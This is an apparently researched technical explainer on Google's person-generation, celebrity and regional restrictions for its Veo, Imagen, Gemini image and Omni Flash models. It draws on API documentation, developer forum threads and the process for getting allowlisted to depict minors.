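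In May 2025, Google Cloud described the approval more broadly, warning customers that a project might need approval "for person or child generation", depending on the text or image prompt. It told them to contact their Google account representative. In the same passage, it said Veo could generate people of all ages, although neither of the listed values permitted children.

For text prompts, the Gemini API is the more permissive of the two platforms, and developers cannot choose a stricter setting. In early 2026, the Gemini API had the stricter documented default for Imagen 4, so a developer who expected Veo to follow the same pattern would have been wrong.

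Vertex AI's larger batches also make blocked output easier to handle, because a customer who requests four videos may still receive some if the filters remove others.

### The retirement of Veo 2 and Veo 3

Google announced on 15 June 2026 that it would shut down Veo 2, Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast on the Gemini API on 30 June. Google Cloud set the same shutdown date for Veo 2 on Vertex AI, where it had been released on 27 May 2025. It recommended `veo-3.1-generate-001` as the replacement for Veo 2 and the standard Veo 3, and `veo-3.1-fast-generate-001` for Veo 3 Fast.

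Google seems to have kept to the schedule, at least for Veo 2. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), Google revised the Veo 2 model page in early September to say that the model had shut down on 30 June. The June copy of the guide, which lists three values for Veo 2, therefore dates from the last day Gemini API customers could expect to use them.

Under the June notice, customers could move to either the Veo 3.1 preview models on the Gemini API or the generally available Veo 3.1 models on Google Cloud's platform. The notice didn't mention that the two have different person-generation controls. For example, a company that used Veo 2 with `dont_allow` to make videos of empty hotel rooms from text could keep that rule on Google Cloud by sending `disallow`. It couldn't keep it on the Gemini API, where Veo 3.1 no longer supported `dont_allow` and the only permitted value allowed people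 of any age.

Moving to Google Cloud placed new limits on Veo 3 customers who made family scenes from text. The Gemini API had allowed children in those scenes, but Google Cloud excluded them by default. To include them, customers needed Google's approval and had to set a different person-generation value. They could avoid this change by staying on the Gemini API, though perhaps only for a few months. On 30 September, Tech Dev Notes reported that Google had set 22 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the Gemini API's three Veo 3.1 preview models, and that their entries now named a Gemini Omni Flash model, presumably as the replacement.

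Google's change log for the Gemini API has no entry for the Veo 3.1 shutdown up to 13 October, so it is unconfirmed whether Google turned the models off as planned. Google Cloud still listed the standard and Fast versions of Veo 3.1 on 19 November. If Google closed the preview models on schedule, the Gemini API's one-value rules ended with them, and developers using Veo must now follow Google Cloud's rules.

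## Person and celebrity settings in the Gemini models

Google replaced Imagen with the Gemini image models, which it also calls Nano Banana. Google told Firebase developers that these models don't support `personGeneration`, but Vertex AI's interface definitions include a `personGeneration` field and a `prominentPeople` field for public figures.

### The four values of personGeneration

On Vertex AI, both fields belong to `ImageConfig`, the part of a request that also sets the picture's shape and size. Google Cloud defines four values for the person setting:

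| Value | Effect |
|---|---|
| `PERSON_GENERATION_UNSPECIFIED` | The model decides whether to show people |
| `ALLOW_ALL` | Adults and children may appear |
| `ALLOW_ADULT` | Adults may appear, but not children |
| `ALLOW_NONE` | No people may appear |

The last three values correspond to Imagen's. The first is less predictable than Imagen's default because Google documented a value for that default, whereas Google Cloud describes the Gemini models' default behavior as "unspecified". Firebase adds that the models can generate people by default, but doesn't mention age. A developer who requests a picture of a family at breakfast without setting the field can expect people in it, but can't tell from either page whether Google permits children.

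Some third-party software still uses Imagen's `dont_allow` in place of `ALLOW_NONE`. LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' models in one format, lists `DONT_ALLOW` for Gemini image models on Vertex AI and uses it in an example for `gemini-3.1-flash-image`. It forwards the settings unchanged, so Google receives a value that isn't in its own definition. If Google rejects the request, the developer finds out immediately, but if Google ignores the value, the model can draw people and the developer may not notice for some time. LiteLLM's sample prompt wouldn't reveal the problem because it describes a nano banana on a desk, with no people.

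Imagen libraries also use inconsistent names for person-generation settings. React Native Firebase's *Variable ImagenPersonFilterLevel* has a constant called `BLOCK_ALL` that sends `dont_allow`, while GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Generation.Image*, for the Elixir programming language, accepts both `allow_none` and `dont_allow`. Google's .NET library may not catch a mistake because Google defines the field as ordinary text, which can contain any word.

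### A separate setting for public figures

Imagen never had a separate control for celebrities. Google's *Interface GenerateImagesConfig* defines the settings for an Imagen request, and its only setting for people is `personGeneration`. Google decided whether `allow_adult` included celebrities, and later changed that rule.

The Gemini models' `prominentPeople` field offers that choice. Google's *Enum ProminentPeople.Known* lists three values. `ALLOW_PROMINENT_PEOPLE` permits public figures and `BLOCK_PROMINENT_PEOPLE` forbids them. With `PROMINENT_PEOPLE_UNSPECIFIED`, or if the request omits the field, the default is to allow them. A company that wants ordinary adults in its advertisements, with no children or famous faces, would put this in its request:

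```json
{
  "generationConfig": {
    "imageConfig": {
      "personGeneration": "ALLOW_ADULT",
      "prominentPeople": "BLOCK_PROMINENT_PEOPLE"
    }
  }
}
```

According to Google, `personGeneration` takes precedence if a request uses both fields. In the definition's one example, `ALLOW_NONE` blocks everyone, whatever the celebrity setting. The table applies the same principle to the other combinations, on the assumption that a person must satisfy both settings to appear.

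| | `ALLOW_PROMINENT_PEOPLE` | `BLOCK_PROMINENT_PEOPLE` |
|---|---|---|
| `ALLOW_ALL` | Anyone, including famous adults and children | Adults and children who aren't famous |
| `ALLOW_ADULT` | Any adult, famous or not | Adults who aren't famous |
| `ALLOW_NONE` | Nobody | Nobody |

An image must satisfy both settings. For example, a picture of a famous child actor is allowed only with `ALLOW_ALL` and `ALLOW_PROMINENT_PEOPLE`. `ALLOW_ADULT` blocks it because of the child's age, even when `ALLOW_PROMINENT_PEOPLE` is set.

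The right-hand column is less certain than the left. The precedence rule, read literally, could mean that `ALLOW_ALL` overrides `BLOCK_PROMINENT_PEOPLE` and allows celebrities. The celebrity block would then work only when `personGeneration` was unset, making it nearly useless to developers who also wanted to control the ages of the people generated. Google probably didn't intend that, but its one example doesn't settle the question because it uses `ALLOW_NONE`, which would block everyone under either reading.

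A developer could test the celebrity block by requesting a picture of the same famous actor twice, using `ALLOW_ALL` both times and changing only the celebrity setting. If Google returned the picture with celebrities allowed and refused it with celebrities blocked, the block would be working. Two refusals would be inconclusive, since another filter could be responsible. The developer would need to repeat the test a few times because the output varies.

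Google doesn't define who counts as prominent, beyond the word "celebrities" in brackets. A film star presumably counts, but a developer would have to test whether a town mayor or a video blogger with 200,000 followers does.

### Where the settings work

Google added the person setting to the Gemini image models before the celebrity one. NewReleases' *pypi google-genai 1.57.0* (2026), a copy of the release notes for Google's Python toolkit, records the addition of `PersonGeneration` to `ImageConfig` "for Vertex Gempix" on 7 January 2026. Gempix appears to be an internal name for the Gemini image models. A February 2026 copy of pub.dev's *GoogleCloudAiplatformV1ImageConfig class*, which defines the same interface for the Dart programming language, has the person setting but not the celebrity setting, `prominentPeople`.

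The published definitions still differ:

| Definition | `personGeneration` | `prominentPeople` |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI, Dart library, February 2026 | Yes | No |
| Vertex AI, Python library, June 2026 | Yes | No |
| Vertex AI, .NET library, undated | Yes | Yes |
| Firebase, web toolkit, undated | No | No |

The June row comes from Google Cloud's *google.cloud.aiplatform v1.types.ImageConfig*. The celebrity field may be missing there because Google hadn't introduced the setting yet, or because it hadn't updated that library. The Firebase row comes from Firebase's *ImageConfig interface*, which has settings only for the picture's aspect ratio and size.

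Firebase's toolkit works with Vertex AI as well as the Gemini API, so its statement that the Gemini models don't support `personGeneration` seems to contradict the Vertex AI definitions. In the same migration table, Firebase also marks the choice of image format as unsupported and says the models always return PNG files. Yet the Vertex AI definition includes an output format option, for which LiteLLM lists JPEG, PNG and WebP. The table therefore seems to describe what developers can do through Firebase, and it isn't good evidence that the models ignore the person setting when a program calls Vertex AI directly.

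The settings are probably unavailable to developers who use the Gemini API with a simple API key, though the evidence is mostly a lack of documentation. The January release note mentions only Vertex AI, and Google recorded neither field in the Gemini API's change log between January and October 2026.

The definitions don't list which models apply the fields on Vertex AI, so this is harder to establish. Google published the January note seven weeks before it launched Nano Banana 2 (`gemini-3.1-flash-image`), so the person setting was probably first meant for an older model. LiteLLM's example pairs the setting with Nano Banana 2, but an example in another company's documentation doesn't show how Google handles the request. Google deprecated Nano Banana 2 in favour of Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October 2026. Firebase has since updated its guide for the new model and still marks the person setting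 as unsupported.

Anyone who depends on `ALLOW_NONE` should test it on the exact model they plan to use, with a prompt that would normally produce people, such as a railway platform at rush hour. If people appear in the images, the setting isn't working.

Developers who stay with Firebase have to describe the people they want in the prompt and check the result. They also get only one image per request, whereas Imagen could return up to four. Firebase suggests repeating the request to get more, and its sample code checks for a response with no image.

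### Gemini Omni Flash has no documented person setting

Google made a similar change for video. It released a preview of Gemini Omni Flash on 30 June 2026 and the general version, `gemini-omni-1.1-flash`, on 27 August. By September, Google recommended Omni Flash as the default for video because it kept characters more consistent and let users edit videos through conversation.

The Omni Flash guide for the Gemini API documents settings for the video's shape, resolution and delivery, and for the type of task, such as editing or extending a clip. None controls whether people appear or how old they may be. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) doesn't mention a person setting either, but it dates from May, when the model was available only in consumer products such as the Gemini app and YouTube.

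In place of a setting, Google applies fixed rules:

| Content | Rule for Omni Flash |
|---|---|
| People described in a text prompt | No specific rule; safety filters check the prompt and the finished video |
| Uploaded images of "certain recognizable people" | Not supported |
| Uploaded images of minors | Not supported in parts of Europe; no rule stated for other places |
| Speech in uploaded videos | No voice editing, and no added dialogue if someone in the clip is already talking |

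Omni Flash's rule on minors is looser than Veo's in most of the world. On the Gemini API, Veo 3.1 had no permitted value that allowed a photograph of two parents and their six-year-old. Omni Flash's guide doesn't forbid that photograph outside the listed European countries. Omni Flash can also extend an uploaded video of up to ten seconds, which Veo couldn't do on the Gemini API. A parent outside those countries could upload a home movie of a child and ask for a continuation without breaking any rule in the guide. Google's filters might still block the request, since the guide doesn't describe everything they block.

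The speech rule limits users' ability to change what a real person says in a video. Google DeepMind says the model can make such changes, but the company restricted the feature while it studied how to release it safely. Users can still make a silent person in an uploaded clip move in new ways.

Developers who want an Omni Flash video without people must ask for that in the prompt. The model has no `negativePrompt` parameter, and Google advises writing exclusions into the main prompt, with phrases such as "No dialogue". A hotel company that wants a video of an empty lobby could write "no people", but, like Veo's negative prompt, the phrase wouldn't block a video in which a guest appeared. For a stricter rule, the company could use Veo 3.1 on Google Cloud with `disallow`.

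### A licensed artist

The ban on recognizable people can block a video even when the person has agreed to it. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost described a planned consumer service that would make short videos of a celebrity artist, alone or with the customer. The developer reported having a signed licence from the artist and the artist's agency that covered AI-generated video. Customers would upload their own photographs and consent to this use, and the service would label every video as AI-generated.

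Xerost uploaded a reference photo of the artist to the Omni Flash preview through Google Cloud's web console. Google rejected the photo before generation began, with a message that the input contained "certain prominent individuals" and broke Google's responsible AI practices. Users could send feedback if they thought the rejection was a mistake, but the message had no support code.

The developer asked whether the filter applied regardless of rights, whether a contract or review could lift it, whether there was anywhere to test the service, and whether another Google product supported licensed likenesses. The only reply answered none of these questions. It advised contacting a sales representative or asking on the Google Cloud forum, and the thread doesn't identify its author as a Google employee. Google may arrange the use of licensed likenesses privately with large customers, but nothing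 in the thread confirms this or rules it out.

Nothing in Xerost's account suggests that the filter malfunctioned. The photo showed a prominent person, and the filter couldn't account for the licence because the documented request has no field for one. A filter based on fame also does little to protect people who aren't famous, since it could accept a photo of a private person who was never asked for permission.

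Switching to a Gemini image model probably wouldn't solve the problem. The default `prominentPeople` setting on Vertex AI would allow a still picture of the artist, if the model could draw a good likeness from a text prompt. But Xerost would have to upload that picture to animate it with Omni Flash, and the same filter would probably recognise the artist again.

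## Restrictions in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa

In July 2026, Google listed different Gemini API `personGeneration` values for "EU, UK, CH, MENA locations" (CH is Switzerland, and MENA is the Middle East and North Africa). Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 accepted only `allow_adult` there. Veo 2 accepted `allow_adult` and `dont_allow`, and defaulted to `dont_allow`.

| Request | Values elsewhere | Values in the listed regions |
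|---|---|---|
| Veo 2, text prompt | All three | `allow_adult` or `dont_allow` (default) |
| Veo 2, starting image | `allow_adult` or `dont_allow` | The same two, with `dont_allow` as the default |
| Veo 3 and 3.1, text prompt | `allow_all` only | `allow_adult` only |
| Veo 3.1, extension of an earlier clip | `allow_all` only | `allow_adult` only |
| Veo 3 and 3.1, starting image | `allow_adult` only | `allow_adult` only |

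Google required `allow_adult` everywhere for Veo 3 and 3.1 requests with a starting image, so the regional rule affected only text prompts and extensions. For a video made from text, a developer in Chicago had to allow people of all ages, while a developer in Lyon had to exclude children, even from a scene of a family at breakfast. On paper, the rule also gave European developers an adults-only control for text prompts that Veo 3.1 customers elsewhere no longer had.

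Veo 2's default setting prohibited generating people, which could surprise developers. For example, if a developer in Lyon requested a video of a waiter carrying a tray without setting the person-generation parameter, the default prohibited showing the waiter.

Google didn't name the countries it counts as MENA, and definitions differ over Turkey and Sudan, among others. The Turkish children's platform that asked for approval couldn't have told from the guide which rule applied to it. "EU" is precise, but it excludes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are in the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU. Read literally, the rule treated developers in those three countries like developers in the United States.

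Google had documented regional limits for Veo by 15 September 2025, when the `personGeneration` entry in its Chinese guide referred readers to them. The same entry in *Generate videos with Veo 3*, from July 2025, does not mention them. The limits may still be older, since Google wrote a separate line for Veo 2 and a user in Spain ran into a country restriction during that model's free trial.

Imagen's regional rule was milder. Developers in some regions, presumably the same ones, couldn't use `allow_all` through the Gemini API but could still use the other two values. Because `allow_adult` was Imagen's default on this API, a European developer who never changed the setting wouldn't have noticed the limit.

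### Conflicting instructions for text prompts

For a text prompt to Veo 3.1, Google's table of parameters permitted only `allow_all`, while its list of limitations permitted only `allow_adult` in the listed regions. A developer who applied both rules there would have had no valid value to send. Google most likely meant the regional value to replace the general one, since the table refers readers to the limitations, but it didn't say so explicitly.

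The API followed the general rule in at least one case from inside the EU. AMIS_CAMEROON, the developer in Sweden who posted *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation*, had created the project on 22 July 2026 and received an error message describing `allow_adult` as "currently not supported". Google's error dashboard showed ten bad requests and seven that exceeded a quota over three days, but it didn't show how many of the ten failed because of the person setting.

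AMIS_CAMEROON pointed out that `allow_adult` was the only value Google documented for Sweden. The reply, probably from Google's forum support, didn't mention the region. It advised sending `allow_all`, which the regional rule forbade, or omitting the parameter. This advice could have removed the adults-only limit from a project whose owner wanted it.

Google may never have built the regional exception into the API, or it may have dropped the exception without correcting the guide. The API may also have treated the request as coming from outside Europe, for instance because the developer's program ran on a rented server in the United States. AMIS_CAMEROON didn't report trying `allow_all`, which would have helped narrow this down. If the API had accepted it, that would have shown that the regional rule wasn't in force for that project. If the API had refused both values, a developer in Sweden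 would have had no explicit way to request people from text.

A second developer in Sweden, Khaled_Ali1, used nearly the same title, *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation*. Khaled_Ali1 ran a small online shop and wanted to make advertisements in which an adult presenter talks about a product to the camera. He or she asked Google to approve the project for `allow_adult` on the Gemini API but didn't quote an error, so the post isn't evidence that the API had refused a request. The reply treated this as a question about Vertex AI, although the post named the Gemini API, and suggested a sales representative or the Google Cloud forum. The answer AMIS_CAMEROON received suggests that no approval was necessary.

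Other users heard that the regional rule still applied. In mid-2026, matstops asked in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation* why Veo 3.1 had blocked a request, and the reply repeated the regional rule word for word as one possible cause. matstops answered that Google was identifying private people as public figures, which suggests the celebrity filter may have been the cause instead.

### Pictures refused in Spain and England

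In *Any chance Veo2 lifting restrictions on using human images?*, Ganesh_R complained that Veo 2 had stopped accepting pictures of people. A reply, apparently from Google staff, called this a problem that the team was looking into. A later reply reported that it was fixed and that only images of children remained unsupported.

Xisco_72, a user in Spain, then wrote in the thread that they had tried Veo 2 in AI Studio, Google's website for testing its models, and got the message "Images containing humans are not permitted for video generation in your country." Another apparent Google employee confirmed that Veo limited making videos from images in that region and linked to the documentation.

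The documented API rule was less strict than that message. In Spain, Veo 2 accepted `allow_adult` with a starting image, so a developer should have been able to animate a picture of an adult by setting that value. AI Studio may have omitted the setting, which would have triggered the regional default, `dont_allow`. Or Google may have applied a stricter rule to the website than to the API. Ganesh_R reported that in the Asia-Pacific region, AI Studio also blocked pictures of people, but only some of the time. Intermittent faults could explain some refusals in Europe too, but not a message that gives the user's country as the reason.

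A user in England had a similar experience in 2025. In *So google Veo wont let me use images of realistic people*, the user described creating a fictional character with Flux, another company's image model, and wanting the same face in every shot. The user uploaded the picture to Veo or Flow, Google's filmmaking tool, but Google refused it because photorealistic people weren't allowed in the user's country. A filmmaker in the EU reported the same problem with fictional characters.

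A second user recommended AI Studio or the Gemini API, where the same thing had worked for them. The first user asked whether they were in America and didn't get an answer, so their success is little evidence of what works in England. A third user, in South Africa, which isn't in any of the listed regions, had trouble with a reference image on the Gemini API and got a message citing a policy violation.

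### What decides the region

Google doesn't document how it decides whether a request falls under the regional rule. It could use the network address of the computer that sends the request, the billing country, the country of the Google account or the location of Google's server. These can differ for a single request. For example, a Swedish company might run its program on a machine in Virginia and pay through a parent company in Dubai. The request would fall under the general rule if Google used the network address, but under the regional rule if it used the billing country or the company's home country.

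The location of Google's own server is the least likely basis for the restriction, because a Gemini API developer doesn't choose a server region and the refusal in Spain referred to the user's country. AI Studio runs in a browser, so Google could have determined the country from either the network address or the account.

Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* says the model's video limits apply to "users in" certain places, which is ambiguous when a developer builds an app for other people. If an American company's app has customers in France, their requests normally reach Google from the company's server. A check based on the network address would then treat those customers as American. Google could require the company to apply the European limits itself, but the guide doesn't include that requirement.

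### Vertex AI

Google Cloud's instructions for the person setting don't include a regional rule. Imagen customers on Vertex AI could choose a server region, such as `europe-west2` in London or `asia-northeast3` in Seoul, but the default varied only by model. Veo's default was adults only everywhere, so applying the Gemini API's European rule to it would have changed little.

Google Cloud offers the standard Veo 3.1 model only from `us-central1`, a region in the United States, so a European rule for that model could not be based on server location. Google Cloud also states that the Gemini API is not a Google Cloud product and has its own terms, so the regional rule may not carry over.

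Vertex AI was a practical alternative for the two developers in Sweden because it accepted `allow_adult` with a text prompt, as both wanted. The reply that sent Khaled_Ali1 to the Google Cloud forum was based on a misreading of the question, but it pointed to a platform that could have worked. Google Cloud plans to keep the standard Veo 3.1 model until at least 4 May 2027.

### Omni Flash and uploaded video

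As of 29 October 2026, Google lists two regional limits for Gemini Omni Flash. In the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, users can't upload or edit images that contain minors, and they can't edit or extend videos they upload. They can still edit and extend videos that the model generated.

Imagen's limits differ from Veo's in what they cover and where they apply. The table compares the documented rules for a developer in Paris who uses the Gemini API.

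| What the developer wants | Veo 3.1, July 2026 | Omni Flash, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A family with children, from text | Forbidden | No regional limit |
| A video from a photograph of two adults | Permitted | Permitted, unless Google's filter recognises them |
| A video from a photograph that includes a child | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A longer version of the developer's own footage | Unavailable everywhere | Forbidden |
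| A longer version of a clip the model made | Permitted, adults only | Permitted |

According to Google's documentation, a European developer who moved from Veo 3.1 to Omni Flash therefore gained the ability to show invented children. Developers in the Middle East and North Africa gained more, because Google doesn't mention those regions in its limits for Omni Flash. The safety filters may still treat those regions differently, since Google says its filters "vary by region" but doesn't describe how.

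The European limit covers only editing and extending videos, and Google distinguishes reference clips from videos to be edited. Omni Flash accepts up to three reference videos, each up to three seconds long, to show what a person or object looks like. Taken literally, the wording would allow a user in Paris to upload a three-second clip of a colleague and ask for a new scene with that person. Google may not have intended this, and its filters may block it.

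Google also applies the video limit to its consumer service. In June 2026, Google's help page *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* listed the EEA, Switzerland and the UK among the places where people can't upload videos for editing. Agentpedia's *Why Gemini Omni Flash Refuses Your Clips* mentions community reports of the same block in India and some US states. Google's guide doesn't list those places, and the Agentpedia article reports that the model rejects most uploaded videos, so users there may have mistaken an ordinary refusal for a regional block.

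### Google's explanation

Google doesn't explain the regional values in its Veo guide or the regional limits in its Omni Flash guide. The closest thing to an explanation is in the forum thread that the user in England started. One reply, apparently from Google's support staff, described the restrictions as "in line with regulations". A later reply described safety guardrails as necessary "to comply with the law of the land" and to protect people's privacy, safety and dignity.

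Neither reply mentioned a law. By then the conversation had moved on to a different complaint, about a blocked scene of two hands touching, so the replies were a general defence of Google's safety filters and may not have been about the regional rule. The user objected that other companies allow realistic images of people and that no British law forbids them, which is correct as a general statement about the law.

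Google also held Veo 3 back from the EU in its consumer products. The Decoder reported that about 100 hours after the model's launch in 2025, Google opened it to users in 71 more countries, none of them in the EU. Google was therefore handling the EU separately from the start, but the delay may have had nothing to do with children or faces.

### Laws that might explain the rules

Google hasn't linked the rules to any law, so the connections below are inferred. A law that explains the Veo rule should have been in force, or at least expected, by September 2025. It should also cover the listed places and give Google a reason to exclude fictional children.

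| Law | In force | Places covered |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British and Swiss counterparts | May 2018 in the EU; revised Swiss law from September 2023 | EEA, UK, Switzerland |
| EU AI Act, duty to label deepfakes | August 2026 | EU |
| EU AI Act, ban on nudification apps | 2 December 2026 | EU |
| UK offence of sharing intimate images without consent, including faked ones | January 2024 | England and Wales |
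| UK offence of creating such images of adults | February 2026 | England and Wales |
| UK ban on indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children | February 1995 | England and Wales |

Data protection law is a plausible reason for the Omni Flash limits. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and the GDPR gives children specific protection. Someone who uploads a home movie may be sending Google the faces of neighbours and their children who never agreed to it. The GDPR or a similar law also applies in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, and all three laws were in force well before Omni Flash existed.

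The GDPR explains the Veo rule poorly. Google named the EU, so the rule leaves out Norway, where the GDPR applies, and it includes the Middle East and North Africa, where the GDPR isn't local law. More importantly, the rule for Veo 3 and 3.1 changed only text-to-video generation and video extensions. A child generated from a text prompt usually isn't an identifiable person, so there is no personal data to protect. Photographs of real adults, which raise more obvious privacy questions, were as acceptable in France as in the United States.

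Laws on likeness are also an incomplete explanation for the restrictions. Germany has required consent for publishing a person's portrait since 1907, and French courts protect a person's image as part of private life. English law has no general right to one's own image, yet Google applied the same rule there. If Google couldn't tell invented people from real ones, these laws might help explain why AI Studio and Flow blocked realistic faces in Spain and England. They don't explain a rule that bans invented children but allows photographs of adults.

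The AI Act's labelling duty took effect too late to have prompted Google's restrictions, unless the company acted early. Since 2 August 2026, people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes have had to disclose that the content is artificial, but they may still publish it. A deepfake is realistic content that resembles an existing person, place or event and could pass as authentic. Google knew in 2024 that the duty was coming, but excluding children from videos wouldn't satisfy a requirement to label the videos.

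The nudification ban is even less likely to explain the restrictions. It covers AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, not ordinary scenes such as a family eating breakfast. It began to apply on 2 December 2026 through an amendment to the AI Act. The European Commission first proposed that amendment in November 2025, two months after Google's guide had referred to regional limits on Veo.

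British law on intimate images also concerns sexual content, and much of it protects adults, whom `allow_adult` lets developers generate. The law on child abuse images comes closer to explaining the restriction, because it covers invented children. British law has treated a realistic computer-made image of a child like a photograph since 1995, and a 2011 EU directive also covers realistic images. A cautious company could block all images of children so that a filter's mistake could never produce an illegal one. But US federal law also prohibits computer-made abuse images that are indistinguishable from real ones, and Google let American developers generate children from text.

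Google applied one rule across the Middle East and North Africa, although the region has no shared law and its countries' laws are quite different. The United Arab Emirates has penalised altering a person's picture to defame them since January 2022, and Saudi Arabia's data protection law took effect in September 2023. Local attitudes to images of people, or fear of a public scandal, could have mattered as much as legislation, but there is no direct evidence for either.

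Google probably chose a cautious setting for places where it expected more legal or political trouble, without any one law requiring it. Its guide for the newer Omni Flash model offers some support for this, since it lists no limit on invented children in European videos. If a law had required that limit, Google should have carried it over to the new model.

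## Approval to depict minors

A Veo video on Google Cloud can include a child only if the request sets `personGeneration` to `allow_all` and Google has put the customer's project on its allowlist for that feature. In November 2026, Google Cloud still explained, under the Child support codes, that it rejects a request for a child if `personGeneration` isn't `allow_all` "or if the project isn't on the allowlist for this feature".

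In *Request allowlist access for Veo person generation (minors)*, Fahad_Rais had met only the first requirement. The developer was making an animated short film with a fictional child and had chosen "Allow (All ages)" in the web console, but Veo still refused to generate the character and returned a Child code.

Google Cloud customers keep their services, settings and billing in projects. One company can have several, and approval for one presumably doesn't cover the others. In *Imagen on Vertex AI Access Request*, an access form for its older image models, Google Cloud asked for the numbers of the projects to allowlist and the email addresses of the people who needed access, so approval may sometimes have depended on the user too. Consistent with this, manish-sharma quotes an Imagen error in *user is not allowlisted* in which the "project or the user" lacked permission to "turn off child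 detection filter". Going by that wording, the child filter runs for everyone until Google lets a customer turn it off.

### Where Google requires approval

The requirement is clear for Veo on Google Cloud and much less clear for the other models.

| Model and platform | Value that permits children | Approval, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 on Vertex AI | `allow_all` | Required |
| Veo 3.1 on the Gemini API, text prompt | `allow_all`, outside the restricted regions | Not mentioned |
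| Veo 3.1 on the Gemini API, starting image | None | Not mentioned |
| Imagen 4 on Vertex AI | `allow_all`, the documented default in 2026 | Conflicting |
| Gemini image models on Vertex AI | `ALLOW_ALL` | Mentioned only in the list of support codes |

Two Google Cloud pages conflict on whether Imagen 4 requires approval to depict children. In May 2026, the instructions listed `allow_all` as the default and didn't mention approval. In July, the list of codes still included the Child codes for content that the request settings "or allowlisting" didn't permit. If approval had still been necessary, a customer using the default who asked for a family at breakfast would usually have got a refusal, which would be odd for a default setting. Google had probably dropped the requirement for Imagen 4 and left the old description in the list of codes. The allowlisting requirement for children that LangChain4j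 records would then date from the earlier models.

In April 2026, Google Cloud's page on the Gemini image models repeated Imagen's description of the Child codes word for word. The sample error next to it also uses Imagen's format, although the page explains that the Gemini models report blocked images differently. Google may therefore have copied the whole passage from Imagen's page without meaning to require approval.

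Developers' experience also suggests that Gemini's image models don't require approval to depict minors. In *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a developer working on a family advertisement made the picture of the grandson with Gemini 3 Pro's image model and had trouble only when trying to animate it with Veo. In *Safety protocols prevent the use of children*, Michael_Epstein made a picture of a ten-year-old boy with Nano Banana and then had the same problem in Veo. Neither mentions having approval for the still picture.

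As late as May 2026, Firebase warned iPhone app developers that even Imagen's adults-only setting might require Google Cloud's support team to review and approve their use case. The warning probably dates from a period when Google still restricted pictures of adults.

### How to apply

Google Cloud's current page on Veo's filters mentions the allowlist but doesn't explain how to get on it. In September 2025, Google Cloud was still referring Veo customers to their Google account representative. Account representatives serve business customers, and many of the people who publicly asked for approval didn't have one.

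Imagen customers could also use the access form. Besides the project numbers, Google asked for the applicant's name, company, industry and role, the intended use, and how many images they planned to make each month. The form had no separate question about children, parental consent or safeguards, so an applicant had to bring those up under "use case". The reply to manish-sharma advised filling in the form and then contacting an account representative, which suggests the form alone might not have been enough.

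A third route is to ask Google Cloud support. A Google forum representative suggested that LetsPlay, who was trying Veo on a free trial, ask support for allowlisting if the prompt complied with Google's rules. The representative added that paying for the service was very unlikely to change what the filters blocked. However, the free level of Google Cloud support doesn't accept technical tickets. The developer who posted *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594* had only that level, despite paying for usage and a $19.99 monthly Gemini subscription. Gemini's customer support replied that it couldn't change a Vertex AI policy.

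In *Allowlist Request*, Sheldon_Kerr couldn't buy a higher level of support because the developer's project didn't belong to an "organization", which Google Cloud customers can use to group their projects.

Requests involving minors may also go through a separate policy review. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*, someone replying to the Turkish children's platform said that such requests usually need review by Vertex AI's trust and safety team. They recommended contacting official support and mentioning the minors at the start, so that the request would reach the right people. The advice is sensible, but the person doesn't appear to work for Google, and Google's own instructions don't describe such a review.

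Google hasn't published criteria for approving projects that depict minors, or a time limit for answering applications. The closest guidance is a Google employee's post about access to Imagen 3, rather than approval to depict minors. In *A developer's guide to getting started with Imagen 3 on Vertex AI*, Nguyen (2024) wrote that Google was giving priority to businesses with "well-defined use cases" and would answer applications "as soon as possible".

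One applicant from that period, Lowell, got an answer within days. *VertexAI Imagen 3 Access* describes how Lowell received an email titled "Access Granted" and followed its instructions, but still got an error message that the project or user wasn't allowlisted for Imagen 3. Lowell submitted the form again and received the same email a few days later. The address didn't accept replies, and support passed the problem to someone who hadn't responded. The form had separate entries for Imagen 2 and Imagen 3, and Lowell wondered whether Imagen 3 needed a further approval. Another user doubted that the approval was real. An approval email is worth testing with an actual request before anyone builds a product that depends on it.

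### When Imagen 3 stopped making pictures of adults

Google's approval requirement once covered adults as well as children. Rival117, in *Imagen 3*, had been using Imagen for three weeks when every request with `allow_adult` began to fail. According to the error message, generating images of people was "currently an allowlist-only feature" and users should contact a Google representative. Rival117 asked whether this was a temporary glitch or a new policy, and how to reach a Google representative. The developer accepted the need to protect minors but thought a general-purpose image generator that couldn't draw adults was of little use.

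In mkcoder's thread about over-sensitive filters, another developer reported the same trouble, saying they were already on the allowlist and had used `allow_adult` for weeks before every call failed. The developer guessed that Google had reset the list when it opened Imagen 3 to everyone.

Alternatively, the developer may have had only the approval that Google required for using Imagen 3 before its general release, and never a separate one for generating people. In that case, Google may have started enforcing a second requirement that the developer hadn't known about, rather than lost an existing approval.

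In a third complaint, *Imagen3 broken?*, eelclip had asked for an artistic picture of Italian pasta with tomato sauce "being prepared in a rustic setting". Google refused on the grounds that generating images of children was an allowlist-only feature. The prompt implies a cook, which might have triggered a filter for people, but nothing in it suggests a child. The most likely explanation is a fault in the filter or in the choice of error message.

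The posts don't give a date for this, and the developer's guess about general release could refer to either of two dates. Nguyen described Imagen 3 as "generally available with an allowlist" on 29 August 2024. On 3 December, Google's *Vertex AI customers can generate media with Imagen 3 and Veo* (2024) announced that all Google Cloud customers would get access the following week, and the release notes record the opening on 10 December.

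December 2024 fits better than August because Google had more reason to control pictures of people separately once customers no longer needed approval to use the model. If Rival117 gained access on 10 December, the first error, after three weeks of use, would have come around the end of the month, though it could have come sooner if Rival117 had early access. The episode probably began between mid-December 2024 and early January 2025, but August 2024 remains possible.

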